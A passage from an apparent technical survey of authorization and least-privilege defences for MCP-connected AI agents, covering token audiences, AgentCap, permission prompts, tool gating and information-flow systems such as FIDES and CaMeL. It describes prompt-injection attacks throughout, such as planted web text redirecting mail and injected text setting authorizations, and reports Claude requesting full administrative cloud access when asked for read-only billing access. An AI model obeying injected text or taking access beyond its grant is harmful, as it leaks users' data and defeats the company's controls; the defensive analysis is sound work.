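The researchers could test only servers that let hosts register themselves, so the sample leaves out more than half of the 2,428 OAuth servers they found. Flaws in dynamic registration were the most common category, affecting 96.6% of the sample. This category includes accepting any redirect address from an anonymous host, which is dangerous mainly when the consent page is missing or unclear. The result shows that the protocol's rules are hard to implement, but it doesn't mean an attacker could take over accounts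 on all 119 servers.

### Tokens sent to the wrong service

An access token should name its audience, the one service that may accept it. Suppose Maya uses the same company sign-in for the sales plugin and a lunch-ordering server. If the sales plugin checks only that a token is genuine and current, whoever runs the lunch server can use the token Maya's host sends there to query sales as Maya. If the plugin also checks the audience, it rejects that token, which names the lunch server.

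Forwarding tokens undermines the audience check. Suppose `send_mail` passes Maya's token on to the mail service. The token names the sales plugin, so a mail service that checks audiences will reject it. For forwarding to work, the mail service has to accept tokens meant for another service, and then it can't distinguish a legitimate plugin from a lunch server replaying a stolen token. Maya's host could instead obtain a token for the mail service and give that to the plugin, but then the plugin has to give up its own audience check, because the token names the mail service.

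The MCP specification requires a host to name the intended server in a `resource` parameter when it requests a token, and the server must reject any token issued for a different service. If the server needs to call another service, such as a mail service, it must obtain a separate token from that service's own authorization server. The June 2025 revision introduced the `resource` requirement to keep malicious servers from obtaining access tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

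Developers haven't always followed these rules. Nextcloud MCP Server's *ADR-005*, a design record for a server that connects agents to the file-sharing software Nextcloud, describes forwarding as the default mode and sets out a plan to replace it with token exchange. FastMCP's proxy had a subtler fault. It issued tokens for a general base address instead of the server that the host had named. GitLab's *CVE-2025-69196* (2026) explains that this let a token be reused across MCP servers. Even servers that checked the audience correctly could have accepted each other's tokens, because the tokens themselves named the wrong audience. FastMCP fixed the fault in version 2.14.2.

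### AgentCap: a token for each call

A token with the right user and audience can still permit far more than one task needs. Maya's token for the sales plugin covers every message she might send with it. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies Hardy's remedy to tool calls by using a separate capability token for each one. The model proposes a call, a policy engine decides whether to issue a token for it, and a gateway in front of the tool server verifies the token before passing the call on.

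The company writes the policy in advance. A rule for the sales plugin might look like this:

```
grant send_mail {
  action: write
  resource: "mail/outgoing"
  intent: [send_report]
  trust: >= 0.8
  requires: [query_db]
  ttl: 30s
  budget: 1
  bound_params: [to]
}
```

When the model proposes to mail Tom, it also declares an intent, here `send_report`. The policy engine then makes seven checks in order and refuses the call at the first failure:

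1. AgentCap hasn't sandboxed the agent for earlier behaviour.
2. The tool is in the policy's catalogue.
3. Protected arguments, here the recipient, don't come solely from untrusted content.
4. The policy permits the declared intent for this tool.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds a valid token for each required earlier step, here the query.
7. The new token wouldn't complete a forbidden combination with others the agent holds.

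The third check relies on labels that the policy's author gives to sources. The user's request is trusted, and selected fields, such as an address in the company directory, can be too. Free text from emails and web pages is not. The engine refuses to send mail to `sales@rival.example` if the address appears only in a web page, but accepts the address if Maya's request also contains it.

The fourth check is weaker than it sounds, because the model supplies the intent and an injected instruction can tell it what to declare. The declaration only prevents the agent from using a token issued for one purpose for another, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't treat it as proof of good behaviour.

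The trust score falls by 30% after every refusal and every call the host labels abnormal. From a starting score of 0.8, three such events bring it to 0.56, 0.39 and 0.27. By default, the agent loses write access after the second event and all access after the third. Each normal call raises the score by 1% of the gap between it and 1.

An attacker could also exploit these numbers. The paper's sample rule for sending money requires a score of at least 0.8, as the rule above does. No agent can meet that immediately after a refusal, because even a perfect score would drop to 0.7. An agent at 0.56 needs 79 normal calls to get back to 0.8. Injected text that provokes one refused call could therefore block the user's own payment, even though it can't redirect the money.

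### What an AgentCap token contains

If all seven checks pass, the engine signs a token with these contents:

- the agent and the session
- the action, resource and declared intent
- the issue time, expiry time and number of calls allowed
- the trust score, required steps and forbidden combinations that applied
- the token's own number and a reference to the log entry for the decision

Before forwarding the call, the gateway verifies the token's signature and checks that the token has not expired, been revoked or run out of calls. It also checks that the right agent is presenting the token and that the call matches the token's action and resource.

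The token has no field for the call's arguments. Under the rule above, it would permit one outgoing message within 30 seconds, without naming Tom. The recipient is checked before the token is issued, and this check is effective only if the software that requested the token then sends the same arguments to the gateway. AgentCap's threat model assumes this software is trustworthy. A company could make the token more specific by defining a separate resource for each recipient, but this would make the policy longer.

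### Passing a token to another agent

An agent that coordinates a task may want a second agent to do part of it. In AgentCap, it can pass on a token, but only within the same session and only between types of agent that the policy allows. Write *a* for the token's action, *r* for its resource, *b* for its remaining calls, *e* for its expiry time and *d* for the number of times agents may still pass it on. The new token, marked with a prime, is valid only if

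*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e* and *d*′ < *d*.

Each agent signs the token it hands over. The gateway follows the chain of signatures back to the policy engine's original token and refuses the call if any link is invalid or revoked. A second agent can't gain access just by exchanging messages with the first, because it needs a token of its own or one from this chain.

The rule can narrow a token's time and quantity but not its resource. A coordinator with a token for all outgoing mail can't narrow it to mail for Tom alone. Macaroons, a 2014 credential design that AgentCap cites, are more flexible because any holder can add conditions before passing one on. The inequalities also apply to each new token separately. A coordinator with permission for one payment could give two agents one payment each and still satisfy them, so the gateway has to count both against the original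 budget.

### How well AgentCap worked

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on a newer version of AgentDojo with 949 attacked cases, and on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 cases in which a tool result contains instructions to cause harm or steal data. Each cell in the table gives the figure without AgentCap first, then the figure with it.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success | User's task completed under attack |
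|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6%, 5.1% | 73.6%, 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, 0.0% | 75.7%, 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2%, 8.6% | 74.1%, 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0%, 0.0% | 73.0%, 69.9% |

With no attack under way, AgentCap reduced the share of completed tasks by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. It added less than 0.2 milliseconds to each step.

AgentCap only partly explains the two zeros. The researchers wrote the policies before the runs and used the same enforcement for both models, yet some attacks on GPT-4o succeeded. A fixed policy treats the same call the same way whichever model proposes it, so GPT-5.4 must have proposed none of the harmful calls that the policy would have allowed. A different attack might get it to propose them. The researchers ran each condition once and have not yet tested attackers who adapt to AgentCap.

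On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgentCap and Progent allowed about the same share of attacks, but agents completed 74.9% of their tasks under attack with AgentCap and 59.6% with Progent. The two designs are hard to compare from these results because researchers wrote AgentCap's policies after reading the benchmark's tool definitions and user tasks, while GPT-4o wrote Progent's during each run. A company with a few stable workflows could write policies the way AgentCap's researchers did, but one whose staff ask for something new every day couldn't.

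Smaller tests covered individual mechanisms. AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand a delegated token or reuse it in an unrelated session. In another scenario, it blocked all three malicious calls, whereas tokens with only a time limit and a call limit let eight calls through before the tokens ran out. Those limits restrict the damage but don't distinguish the user's calls from the attacker's.

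### Why tokens help least when the model is the deputy

In the second and third forms, the deputy is ordinary software, and it can look up whose authority applies. `query_db` should use the access of whoever called it, and a proxy should send a code only to a host that the same user approved. A developer can write either rule once, and no text in a database row or web page will change it. Tokens make the rule enforceable by carrying the caller's identity to the service that decides whether to allow the request.

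Hardy's remedy depends on the same property. The compiler's code had one line for writing statistics and another for debugging output, so its programmer could assign a capability to each. A model has no such lines; it receives Maya's request and a stranger's web page in one context and chooses a tool, and therefore which access to use, based on both. Giving the model ten narrow tokens instead of one broad one reduces what a stranger can get it to do, but the model still decides when to use each token.

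*Breaking MCP at the Identity Layer*, from the identity security vendor SlashID, also argues that even sign-in systems that manage consent centrally have gaps "where every token is valid and nothing in the OAuth stack fires".

AgentCap's own results fit this account. The third check stops the model from sending mail to a stranger's address, and it runs before any token exists. A better token wouldn't have stopped the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o, which fell into three groups. Some only had to make the model write a particular answer, which involves no tool call. Others changed an argument that the policy didn't protect, and the rest used a protected argument whose value had arrived through an unlabeled field.

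The labels also don't solve the problem of open-ended requests, such as when a user tells the agent to do whatever Tom asks in his email. Suppose Tom asks for the figures to be sent to a new supplier. AgentCap will refuse if the policy marks the email as untrusted, but if the policy marks it as trusted, anyone who can pose as Tom can choose the recipient.

Tokens help with the first form if the company separates the work before the model reads anything. In the GitHub attack, the owner could have had one agent read the issues with a token for only the public repository. The planted text could still have misled that agent, but it could not have reached the private repositories. If the agent then passed its report to a second agent with broader access, the report could contain the planted instruction, and the company would need data-flow tracking to catch it.

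## Over-broad grants: how they arise and how they are narrowed

A misled agent can do only as much damage as its grant allows, as with the owner's token in the GitHub attack. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* (2026) describes a pilot test with 80 scenarios in which two agents each fell for 20% of the attacks, but one scored 89 times worse on damage. The score combines how sensitive the resource is, the impact of the action, how far it spreads and how hard it is to recover, so broader access may not explain the whole gap.

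A grant is over-broad if it gives a plugin access that the task doesn't need. To produce Maya's report, the plugin needs only the March sales figures, one template and permission to send one message to Tom. An over-broad grant might also cover other functions, other data or other users, or last another two years.

### Scopes that cover a whole server

MCP lets each server define its own scopes, and defining one scope for everything takes the least work. If the sales plugin's developer defines only a scope called `sales`, everyone who signs in gets access to all four functions.

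The protocol can make this worse. Under the November 2025 revision of the MCP specification, a host first requests the scopes the server specifies when it rejects an unauthenticated request. If the server specifies none, the host requests every scope on the server's published list, because a general-purpose host can't determine which ones a sales plugin needs. In the specification, that list is meant to contain only basic scopes. If a developer treats it as documentation and includes every scope, users will grant them all at the first sign-in.

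Even a narrow scope usually limits which functions an agent can call, but not which records they return. In *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 6,835 tools from MCP servers, ordinary web interfaces and the developer framework LlamaIndex. Of these, 4,626 retrieved knowledge, for example by searching documents or looking up database records. In August 2026 the researchers had GPT-5.1 read each retrieval tool's documentation for any limit by document, row, field, user, role or customer organisation. A key that gave access to the whole tool didn't count as a limit. They found no such limit for 2,600 tools (56.2%). The share was 65.3% for tools from MCP servers and 36.2% for those from LlamaIndex.

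A service may filter records even if the filtering is undocumented, so the researchers had Claude Code inspect the source code of 735 plugins for Dify, a platform for building agents. Of these, 560 (76.2%) contained no fine-grained check. The share with no limit at all is probably lower, because the service behind a plugin may still restrict the plugin's credential.

The same team built an attack, ToolSiphon, that shows how much data an agent can leak without record-level limits. It asks the agent ordinary-looking questions and combines the answers. With 200 questions per collection, it recovered an average of 74.3% of the records in six collections of 200 records each. The researchers then divided the records into three membership levels and had the back end filter them by account. With the filter in place, the attack recovered no records above an account's level, but it still recovered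 an average of 68.6% of the records the account was allowed to read.

### Open servers and reused tokens

Scopes can't limit access on a server that doesn't ask for a credential. Zhou and colleagues took 28,715 addresses from two search engines for internet-connected machines, sent each one MCP's opening handshake, and confirmed 7,973 live remote servers. They checked 100 of these by hand and found one false positive. Of the confirmed servers, 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication, which in effect granted access to anyone who could connect, though most of the unauthenticated servers sampled looked like tests or demonstrations.

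*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 687 exposed tools, in a pool of 640 servers, were advertised as able to run shell commands with no authentication. The count relies on names and descriptions, so some of these tools may do less than advertised. But if the sales plugin ran on a server with a working shell tool, a careful limit on `read_file` would achieve little, because a caller could open the same files through the shell.

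Another 29% of the servers in Zhou and colleagues' study relied on static tokens or API keys. People typically create these keys during set-up, before anyone knows exactly what the plugin will need, and granting every permission then is quicker than adding more later. Suppose the sales plugin's developer once planned to collect replies to the reports and gave its mail key permission to read mailboxes. The feature never shipped, but the key can still read mailboxes, and so can every copy of it that a colleague has pasted into another plugin. *Exposed by Design* also reports static tokens with predictable or empty values, which provide almost no protection.

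### Developers and models that ask for too much

Android's history suggests that many excess requests are mistakes. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt et al., 2011) compared the permissions that 940 apps requested with the ones their code could use. About a third of the apps requested more than they needed. The study found signs that developers were trying to keep requests small but had incomplete documentation.

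Agent developers also request broader access because they want the agent to handle requests nobody has foreseen. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of healthcare workflows, acknowledges that exposing whole resources and tools increases what an agent can do. Doing so also exposes sensitive information to a system that produces new data from whatever it receives. The study recommends selecting tools for each objective and dividing the work between agents, which requires somebody to decide for every subtask whether a model needs to receive sensitive data at all.

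Models can make the same mistake when they set up access themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case where someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automated check blocked it.

### Presets such as "full access"

A preset replaces many permission decisions with one. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a program for running agents on a user's own machine, with four presets:

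| Preset | What it generally allows |
|---|---|
| `read-only` | Reading and searching |
| `workspace-write` | File edits in the project, with prompts for broad shell or network actions |
| `full-access` | Ordinary functions of every kind, with some high-risk actions still blocked |
| `plan` | Planning and safe inspection, with no changes to files, memory or tasks |

Maya's report doesn't fit any of them. Under `read-only`, the agent can't send the email. `workspace-write` adds file edits that the report doesn't need, and may still interrupt her whenever the plugin uses the network. `full-access` avoids the interruptions but also allows `fetch_url` and anything else installed on the machine.

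Agentao lets the host's operator refine a preset with rules that allow a call, deny it or prompt the user. Agentao first blocks calls on a fixed list of unsafe actions, then applies the `read-only` restriction and any denials for the current run. It then checks the operator's rules, followed by the preset's own. The first match decides, so an old operator rule that allows shell commands would override the prompts of `workspace-write`. If nothing matches and the function doesn't ask for confirmation, the published procedure allows the call, contrary to the principle of fail-safe defaults.

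Broad settings are common. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any command outright and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly equivalent. If those are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule allowed practically any command.

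### Users who approve out of habit

Felt and colleagues studied how users respond to permissions in *Android Permissions: User Attention, Comprehension, and Behavior* (2012), using an online survey of 308 people and a laboratory study of 25. Only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions while installing an app, and 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. At the time, Android presented the whole list before installation, and a user who objected to one permission could not install the app without granting it.

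Agents usually ask for permission at the moment of action, which gives users more context but also many more questions to answer. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August, the company's figure was 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too.

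In an experiment reported by Anthropic, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so people may refuse more often on their own machines. But the lack of risk wouldn't explain why the rate fell as prompts accumulated.

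Anthropic used the experiment to argue for auto mode, in which a model reviews each call instead of the user. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product and ran the comparison, but the margin is wide enough that moderate bias wouldn't reverse the result. An earlier version did worse on harder cases, missing 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. A model reviewer still has to work out how much the user's request granted. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't clearly agreed to overwrite the project's history.

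Auto mode also narrows existing grants. It suspends rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows any Python command, because commands they allow would otherwise skip the review. The rules take effect again when the user leaves auto mode.

Sandboxing reduces permission prompts by making more calls safe to run without one. In an October 2025 post, *Beyond permission prompts*, Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in its internal use. Other companies' results will depend on how much of their work needs the network or files outside the sandbox. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

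### Asking for a scope when a function needs it

A server can start each user with little access and request more later. The November 2025 revision of MCP describes how, and for the sales plugin it would go like this:

1. Maya signs in and grants only `read`.
2. The model proposes `send_mail`, and her host forwards the call.
3. The server refuses with an `insufficient_scope` error that names `write`.
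4. The host sends Maya back to the sign-in page, where she sees the new request.
5. If she agrees, the host receives a new token and repeats the call.

Managers who never mail a report never grant `write`. The request also comes when Maya can see a reason for it, unlike a list of scopes shown at installation. But an attacker can plant a reason. If a web page contains an instruction to mail the figures to a competitor, step 2 still happens, and Maya receives a genuine request for `write` in the middle of her work.

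The new token in step 5 replaces the old one, so the specification recommends including the scopes the user already has. Otherwise, Maya would gain `write` and lose `read`. As a result, her access grows with each unusual task and doesn't shrink when the task is over. After a year, her token may carry every scope she has needed even once.

### Showing only the tools for the next step

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, treat the list of visible tools as a temporary grant and rebuild it before every step. Their method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), assumes a host that refuses any call to a function not on the list. It needs a formal description of each function, which for `send_mail` might be:

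```
send_mail
  requires:       figures, template
  produces:       mail_sent
  risk:           high
  authorization:  recipient_confirmed
```

RACG searches for the cheapest sequence of functions that leads from the facts established so far to the user's goal. In the researchers' tests, where every step costs 1, the cost of a sequence is

steps + *λ* × (sum of the functions' risks),

with a risk of 0 for low, 1 for medium and 4 for high. A larger *λ* makes RACG accept a longer route to avoid a risky function. It takes the next function on the best route and hides it if its authorization is missing. If that leaves nothing, it shows a function that can supply the authorization, and if none exists, it stops and asks for help.

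| Facts established | Function shown to the model |
|---|---|
| Maya's request | `query_db` |
| Figures | `read_file` |
| Figures and template | `confirm_recipient`, which asks Maya or checks the company directory |
| Figures, template and confirmed recipient | `send_mail` |

If Maya asks only for the March total, sending mail isn't on any sensible route to the goal and `send_mail` never appears.

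Iyer and Babu tested RACG on 182 simulated tasks with 100 tools, 26 of which carried medium or high risk. They wrote three injections each for 80 of the tasks, and their simulated agent obeyed every injection whose target it could see.

| Tools shown | Injections that succeeded | Tasks completed | Risky tools shown without authorization, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100% | 100% | 76.16 |
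| Ten best keyword matches | 100% | 100% | 5.51 |
| All that could run at that moment | 75% | 100% | 3.11 |
| Next on the shortest route, ignoring risk | 25% | 100% | 0.11 |
| RACG with *λ* = 2 | 0% | 100% | 0 |

With *λ* = 0.5, task completion fell to 89%, because RACG chose short routes through functions it then had to hide. Seven commercial and open models had the same rates as the simulated agent, 25% with the shortest route and 0% with RACG. This agreement reflects the test design. The researchers had built 25% of the tasks with a dangerous shortcut, and where possible the test forced the model to pick a tool from the list. The result confirms that a model can't call functions the host withholds, but it is weak evidence of how models respond to injections.

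The guarantee depends on where authorizations come from. When the researchers let injected text set them, attacks succeeded 25% of the time with RACG as well. Some of the benchmark's descriptions are also too permissive. Reading an email supplies the approval needed to delete it. If a company copied this and deleting mail was part of the task, the gate would allow deletion as soon as the agent had opened an attacker's message.

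Iyer and Babu exclude attacks on the arguments of an authorized function, so a company would still need argument rules to stop the March figures from going to the wrong recipient. Their benchmark also states each goal in formal terms. In practice, a person or model has to translate Maya's sentence into `mail_sent`, and a mistake in that translation would produce the wrong grant.

Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, use a simpler division that needs no map of routes. By default, functions that change something are high-risk and functions that only read are low-risk. The agent proposes its calls first. If *S* is the set of functions it proposes, *L* the low-risk functions and *H* the high-risk ones, AgenTRIM then makes available

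- *L*, if *S* ⊆ *L*
- *S*, if *S* ⊆ *H*
- *L*, if *S* contains both kinds.

An agent that proposes `query_db` keeps all its reading functions. If it proposes `query_db` and `send_mail` together, the email waits for a later round. Once the agent proposes `send_mail` alone, a separate model judges the call. This model receives only a short summary of the task's progress. A model writes the summary after each round from the request, the calls so far and their results.

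An attacker could exploit that summary, because the results may contain injected text. For this reason, Anthropic's reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's calls but no tool results. The default division is also too permissive with `fetch_url`, which changes nothing and so would stay available, without a judge, while the agent holds the sales figures. Under Iyer and Babu's labels, it would probably count as high-risk, because they put effects visible to outsiders in that category.

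On AgentDojo's 629 attacked cases, AgenTRIM had a lower attack success rate than the unprotected agent and the benchmark's four built-in defences. It also completed more tasks than the unprotected agent, with and without attacks. Betser and colleagues also compared it with CaMeL, Progent and two other systems. All of them reduced attack success, and AgenTRIM completed the most tasks. This comparison is rough because the results for the other four systems came from their own papers. AgenTRIM took about 1.85 times as long as the unprotected agent and cost twice as much to run.

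In a separate test, instructions hidden in tool descriptions often made unprotected agents call additional tools, but never did so after AgenTRIM had rewritten the descriptions from the tools' observed behaviour. Another test used 1,000 requests and three policies that required a safety function to accompany certain other functions. AgenTRIM broke none of the policies and scored 0.981 out of 1 for choosing the right working functions, compared with 0.318 for the ordinary agent.

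### Removing grants that nobody uses

Both systems narrow what the model can call, but the plugin's database login and mail key still grant as much access as before. Someone has to restrict those credentials separately or let them expire.

Since version 11, released in 2020, Android has withdrawn sensitive permissions from apps that the user hasn't opened for a few months. A short-lived access token for a tool server often doesn't end unused access in this way, because many hosts also hold a refresh token, which they can use to get new access tokens without asking the user. The company has to limit the life of the refresh token too, or revoke it.

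A sensible time limit for unused grants depends on how often the work is done. Maya runs her report once a month, so a rule that removes grants after 30 idle days could cancel hers shortly before she needs it. A 90-day limit would keep her grant and still remove the abandoned permission to read mailboxes, provided the company logs which permissions each call uses. But a 90-day limit would also break a report that somebody runs only at the end of the year.

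Companies may first have to find out which tools their agents can call. AgenTRIM includes a program that reads an agent's code, prompts the agent to use each suspected tool and checks whether the call happens. In tests on 500 agents assembled from a pool of 20 tools, it found 99.7% of the tools and reported none that the agents lacked. It needs an isolated environment because its checks make real tool calls, which can include deleting email.

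### Who makes all these decisions

Suppose ten managers use the sales plugin, and each produces one report a month with three queries, one template and one email. The company could grant access in any of these ways:

| What each decision covers | Number of decisions | Who makes them |
|---|---|---|
| The whole plugin | 1 | An administrator, at installation |
| One function | 4 | An administrator, at installation |
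| One function, or the limit on its folder, tables, sites or recipients | 8, and another whenever a limit has to change | An administrator |
| One report | 120 a year | The managers |
| One call | 600 a year | The managers |

Replacing one decision with eight removes most of the excess. The grant no longer includes the payroll folder, the salary table or outside recipients, and the person deciding has time to think. The eight decisions still require somebody who knows what the plugin does. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) lists this requirement among the drawbacks of restricting access by policy, along with the risk that an error in the policy breaks a function or creates a new vulnerability.

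Going from eight decisions to 600 could in principle remove the rest, since a manager can judge whether this email should go to this person today. But it relies on attention that the testers in Anthropic's experiment mostly didn't have, and the manager will probably have to approve requests from other plugins too.

A better design keeps the eight fixed limits and asks a manager only about exceptions, such as a recipient who isn't on the list. If exceptions come up twice a year, Maya has a fair chance of reading the question. Claude Code's users seem to look harder at rarer and larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although many of the rejected plans may have been bad.

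Fixed limits still need upkeep. When Tom leaves the company, every report to a new colleague will trigger a prompt until somebody adds the new address. Tom's old address causes no errors or prompts, so it can stay on the list for years unless the administrator has set a date to review it.

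## Permitted calls that do harm in combination

Limits on tables and recipients apply to one call at a time, so they can miss harm that takes two calls. Suppose the company lets `query_db` read its customer records because Maya needs them to work out which regions are growing. It also adds an outside design agency to the approved recipients of `send_mail`, because the agency prints regional totals in a brochure. The model then queries the customer records and pastes the rows into a message to the agency. Both calls pass, because Maya may read the records and the agency is an approved recipient, but the agency now has the customers' names and addresses.

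The secret key in Adam and colleagues' `git push` scenario leaked in much the same way. Limits derived from Maya's request wouldn't help if they don't restrict the message body, as is the case with ToolFence's entry for her report.

One remedy is to forbid the sequence. AgentCap refuses a token that would complete a forbidden combination, and *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) also restricts which actions an agent may combine. But someone has to think of each combination, and Muruaga's system needed its own restrictions for every set of tasks in AgentDojo. A simple rule such as "no mail to the agency after a customer query" would stop the leak, but it would also break Maya's work by blocking the brochure totals. Both consist of a query followed by a message, so the software has to follow the data to tell them apart.

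### Spending limits for several agents

Money is easier to track because amounts can be added up, but a limit on each agent doesn't limit the total, as with AgentCap's delegated payments. If Maya's assistant gives two helpers a $50 limit each for market data, and each buys a $40 report, both purchases pass every check and the company spends $80.

Wei and Xiong propose a shared ledger that reserves money before each purchase. With a budget *B*, it accepts a reservation only if

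reserved + spent ≤ *B*

still holds afterwards. The check and the reservation have to be a single step, or both helpers could read a balance of $50 before either spends anything. Each purchase also needs an identifier that stays the same when an agent retries after a timeout, so that the shop doesn't charge twice.

A budget for each task leaves another gap, because an attacker can split one goal into many tasks. Wei and Xiong therefore add a budget for each user. If Maya has $50 in total and each task spends $5, the ledger refuses the eleventh task. Surapani and colleagues name limits on aggregated actions as one of the two main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

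### Labels that travel with data

Information-flow control labels data and carries the labels over to anything a program computes from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents in FIDES, a Microsoft system whose labels record who may read a piece of data and whether it came from a trusted source.

Write *R*(*x*) for the permitted readers of *x*. If the model computes *z* from *x* and *y*, then

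*R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*),

and *z* counts as untrusted if either input was. A message passes the reader rule if all its recipients belong to *R*(body). In Maya's case, the labels could look like this:

| Data | Permitted readers | Trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Maya, Tom | Yes |
| Report template | Maya, Tom, the agency | Yes |
| Draft made from both | Maya, Tom | Yes |
| The same draft after the model reads an outside web page | Maya, Tom | No |

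The draft can go to Tom but not to the agency. Rewording or translating it doesn't change this, because the label depends on the information used to write the draft, not on its text.

Costa and colleagues' other rule allows a consequential call only if no untrusted data influenced it. A company can require outgoing messages to pass both rules or only one of them. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) accept either rule in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, reasoning that a disclosure in a trusted context is deliberate. Accepting either rule stops an attacker's web page from causing a leak of the customer records, but if the model pastes in the rows by mistake, with no untrusted text involved, the message still goes out. To prevent that mistake, the company has to require both rules.

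Before a call runs, the check also has to account for data the call itself will read. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) describe a function that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one call. The agent holds nothing confidential before the call, so a check of its current label would let the email through. Their system works out the label the call would produce and checks the recipient against that label.

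Labels don't track information that an agent reveals through its choices. If the assistant writes to the agency only in months when a large customer cancels, the agency can infer the cancellation from a message that contains no customer data. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would require forbidding almost any outside call after the assistant reads confidential data.

### CaMeL and FIDES

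An ordinary agent puts every tool result into one context, so each new output carries the combined restrictions of everything the model has read. Two systems from 2025 avoid this by keeping tool results out of the context of the model that plans the task.

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, has a planning model write a short program from the user's request alone. For Maya's report, it might be:

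```python
rows = query_db("SELECT region, SUM(amount) FROM sales GROUP BY region")
body = ask_isolated_model("Summarise these figures", rows)
send_mail("tom@example.com", body)
```

An interpreter runs the program. It records the sources and permitted readers of every value, and runs a policy function before each tool call (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). An instruction hidden in the rows could distort the summary, but it couldn't add a second message, because the planning model never reads the rows.

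This design rules out requests such as "do whatever Tom asks in his email", where the plan depends on what the agent finds. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) saw a planning model get around the restriction. When told to follow the instructions in a file, the model wrote a loop that could turn each instruction into a call to the matching tool. Two attacks succeeded this way with policy checks off. In one category of tests, 138 of 141 injections got through on one model without the checks, and none did with them. A system that separates the models therefore still needs the labels.

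FIDES lets the model call tools and receive results as usual, but replaces untrusted results with variable names. The model can pass a variable to another function without reading its contents, or have an isolated model answer a question about them. It can also open the variable, but then the main model's context counts as untrusted and many calls become unavailable.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when no attack was under way.

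| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The researchers counted 152 successful injections against the unprotected agent and none against either agent with checks. Their headline claim is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same checks. However, its completion rate was 16 to 46 percentage points lower than that of the unprotected agent. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised the travel score from 41% to 68%.

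The security result depends on favourable labelling. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but a company can't know in advance which fields its attackers will write to.

CaMeL's losses look larger in a rerun by the *SecureClaw* researchers, who built a competing defence. *SecureClaw* reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their set-up, which may have reduced the number of tasks it completed. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss in earlier systems, including CaMeL and FIDES, at up to 30% on AgentDojo.

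### The 2026 successors

Kolluri and colleagues' system, Prudentia, builds directly on FIDES. It tells the planning model which labels and rules apply, so the model can look for a plan that complies. It also lets the model ask the user to endorse untrusted data. If Maya receives a to-do list with ten items, she can endorse the list once instead of approving ten calls, but a careless endorsement lets all ten go ahead.

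With the model o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that asks before every consequential call. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals across all the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed about 37 and completed slightly more tasks. The researchers counted the calls that would need approval without involving any real users, and assumed that users would approve the legitimate calls and stop the attacks.

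When APPA blocks a call, it lists ways to make the call acceptable, such as completing a missing step, redacting the data or getting permission for that exact call. It can also open a temporary branch to read untrusted material. If Maya's assistant needs the brochure deadline from the agency's website, the branch reads the page and returns only a date. A malicious page could supply a false date, but it couldn't insert an instruction into the main conversation.

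On 20 simulated business workflows, APPA completed 87% to 91% of the runs, and none of 600 attacks on it succeeded. Two versions of FIDES completed 36% to 46%, and attacks on them succeeded 26% to 35% of the time. The comparison is unfair to FIDES because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote its policies themselves and left out several rules that the workflows tested. In a more informative experiment on APPA alone, removing the suggested remedies lowered its completion rate on one model to 35.0%, and removing the branches lowered it to 56.5%. Attacks still failed in both cases.

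The most striking result comes from Garby, Gordon and Sands, who report that their own system, Randori, achieves near-perfect security with no loss of completed tasks. Prudentia's gains are smaller but easier to trust, because its researchers compared it with FIDES on the same code, benchmark and policies. APPA's design looks more promising for long tasks that a single refusal would otherwise end.

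### Granting effects instead of tools

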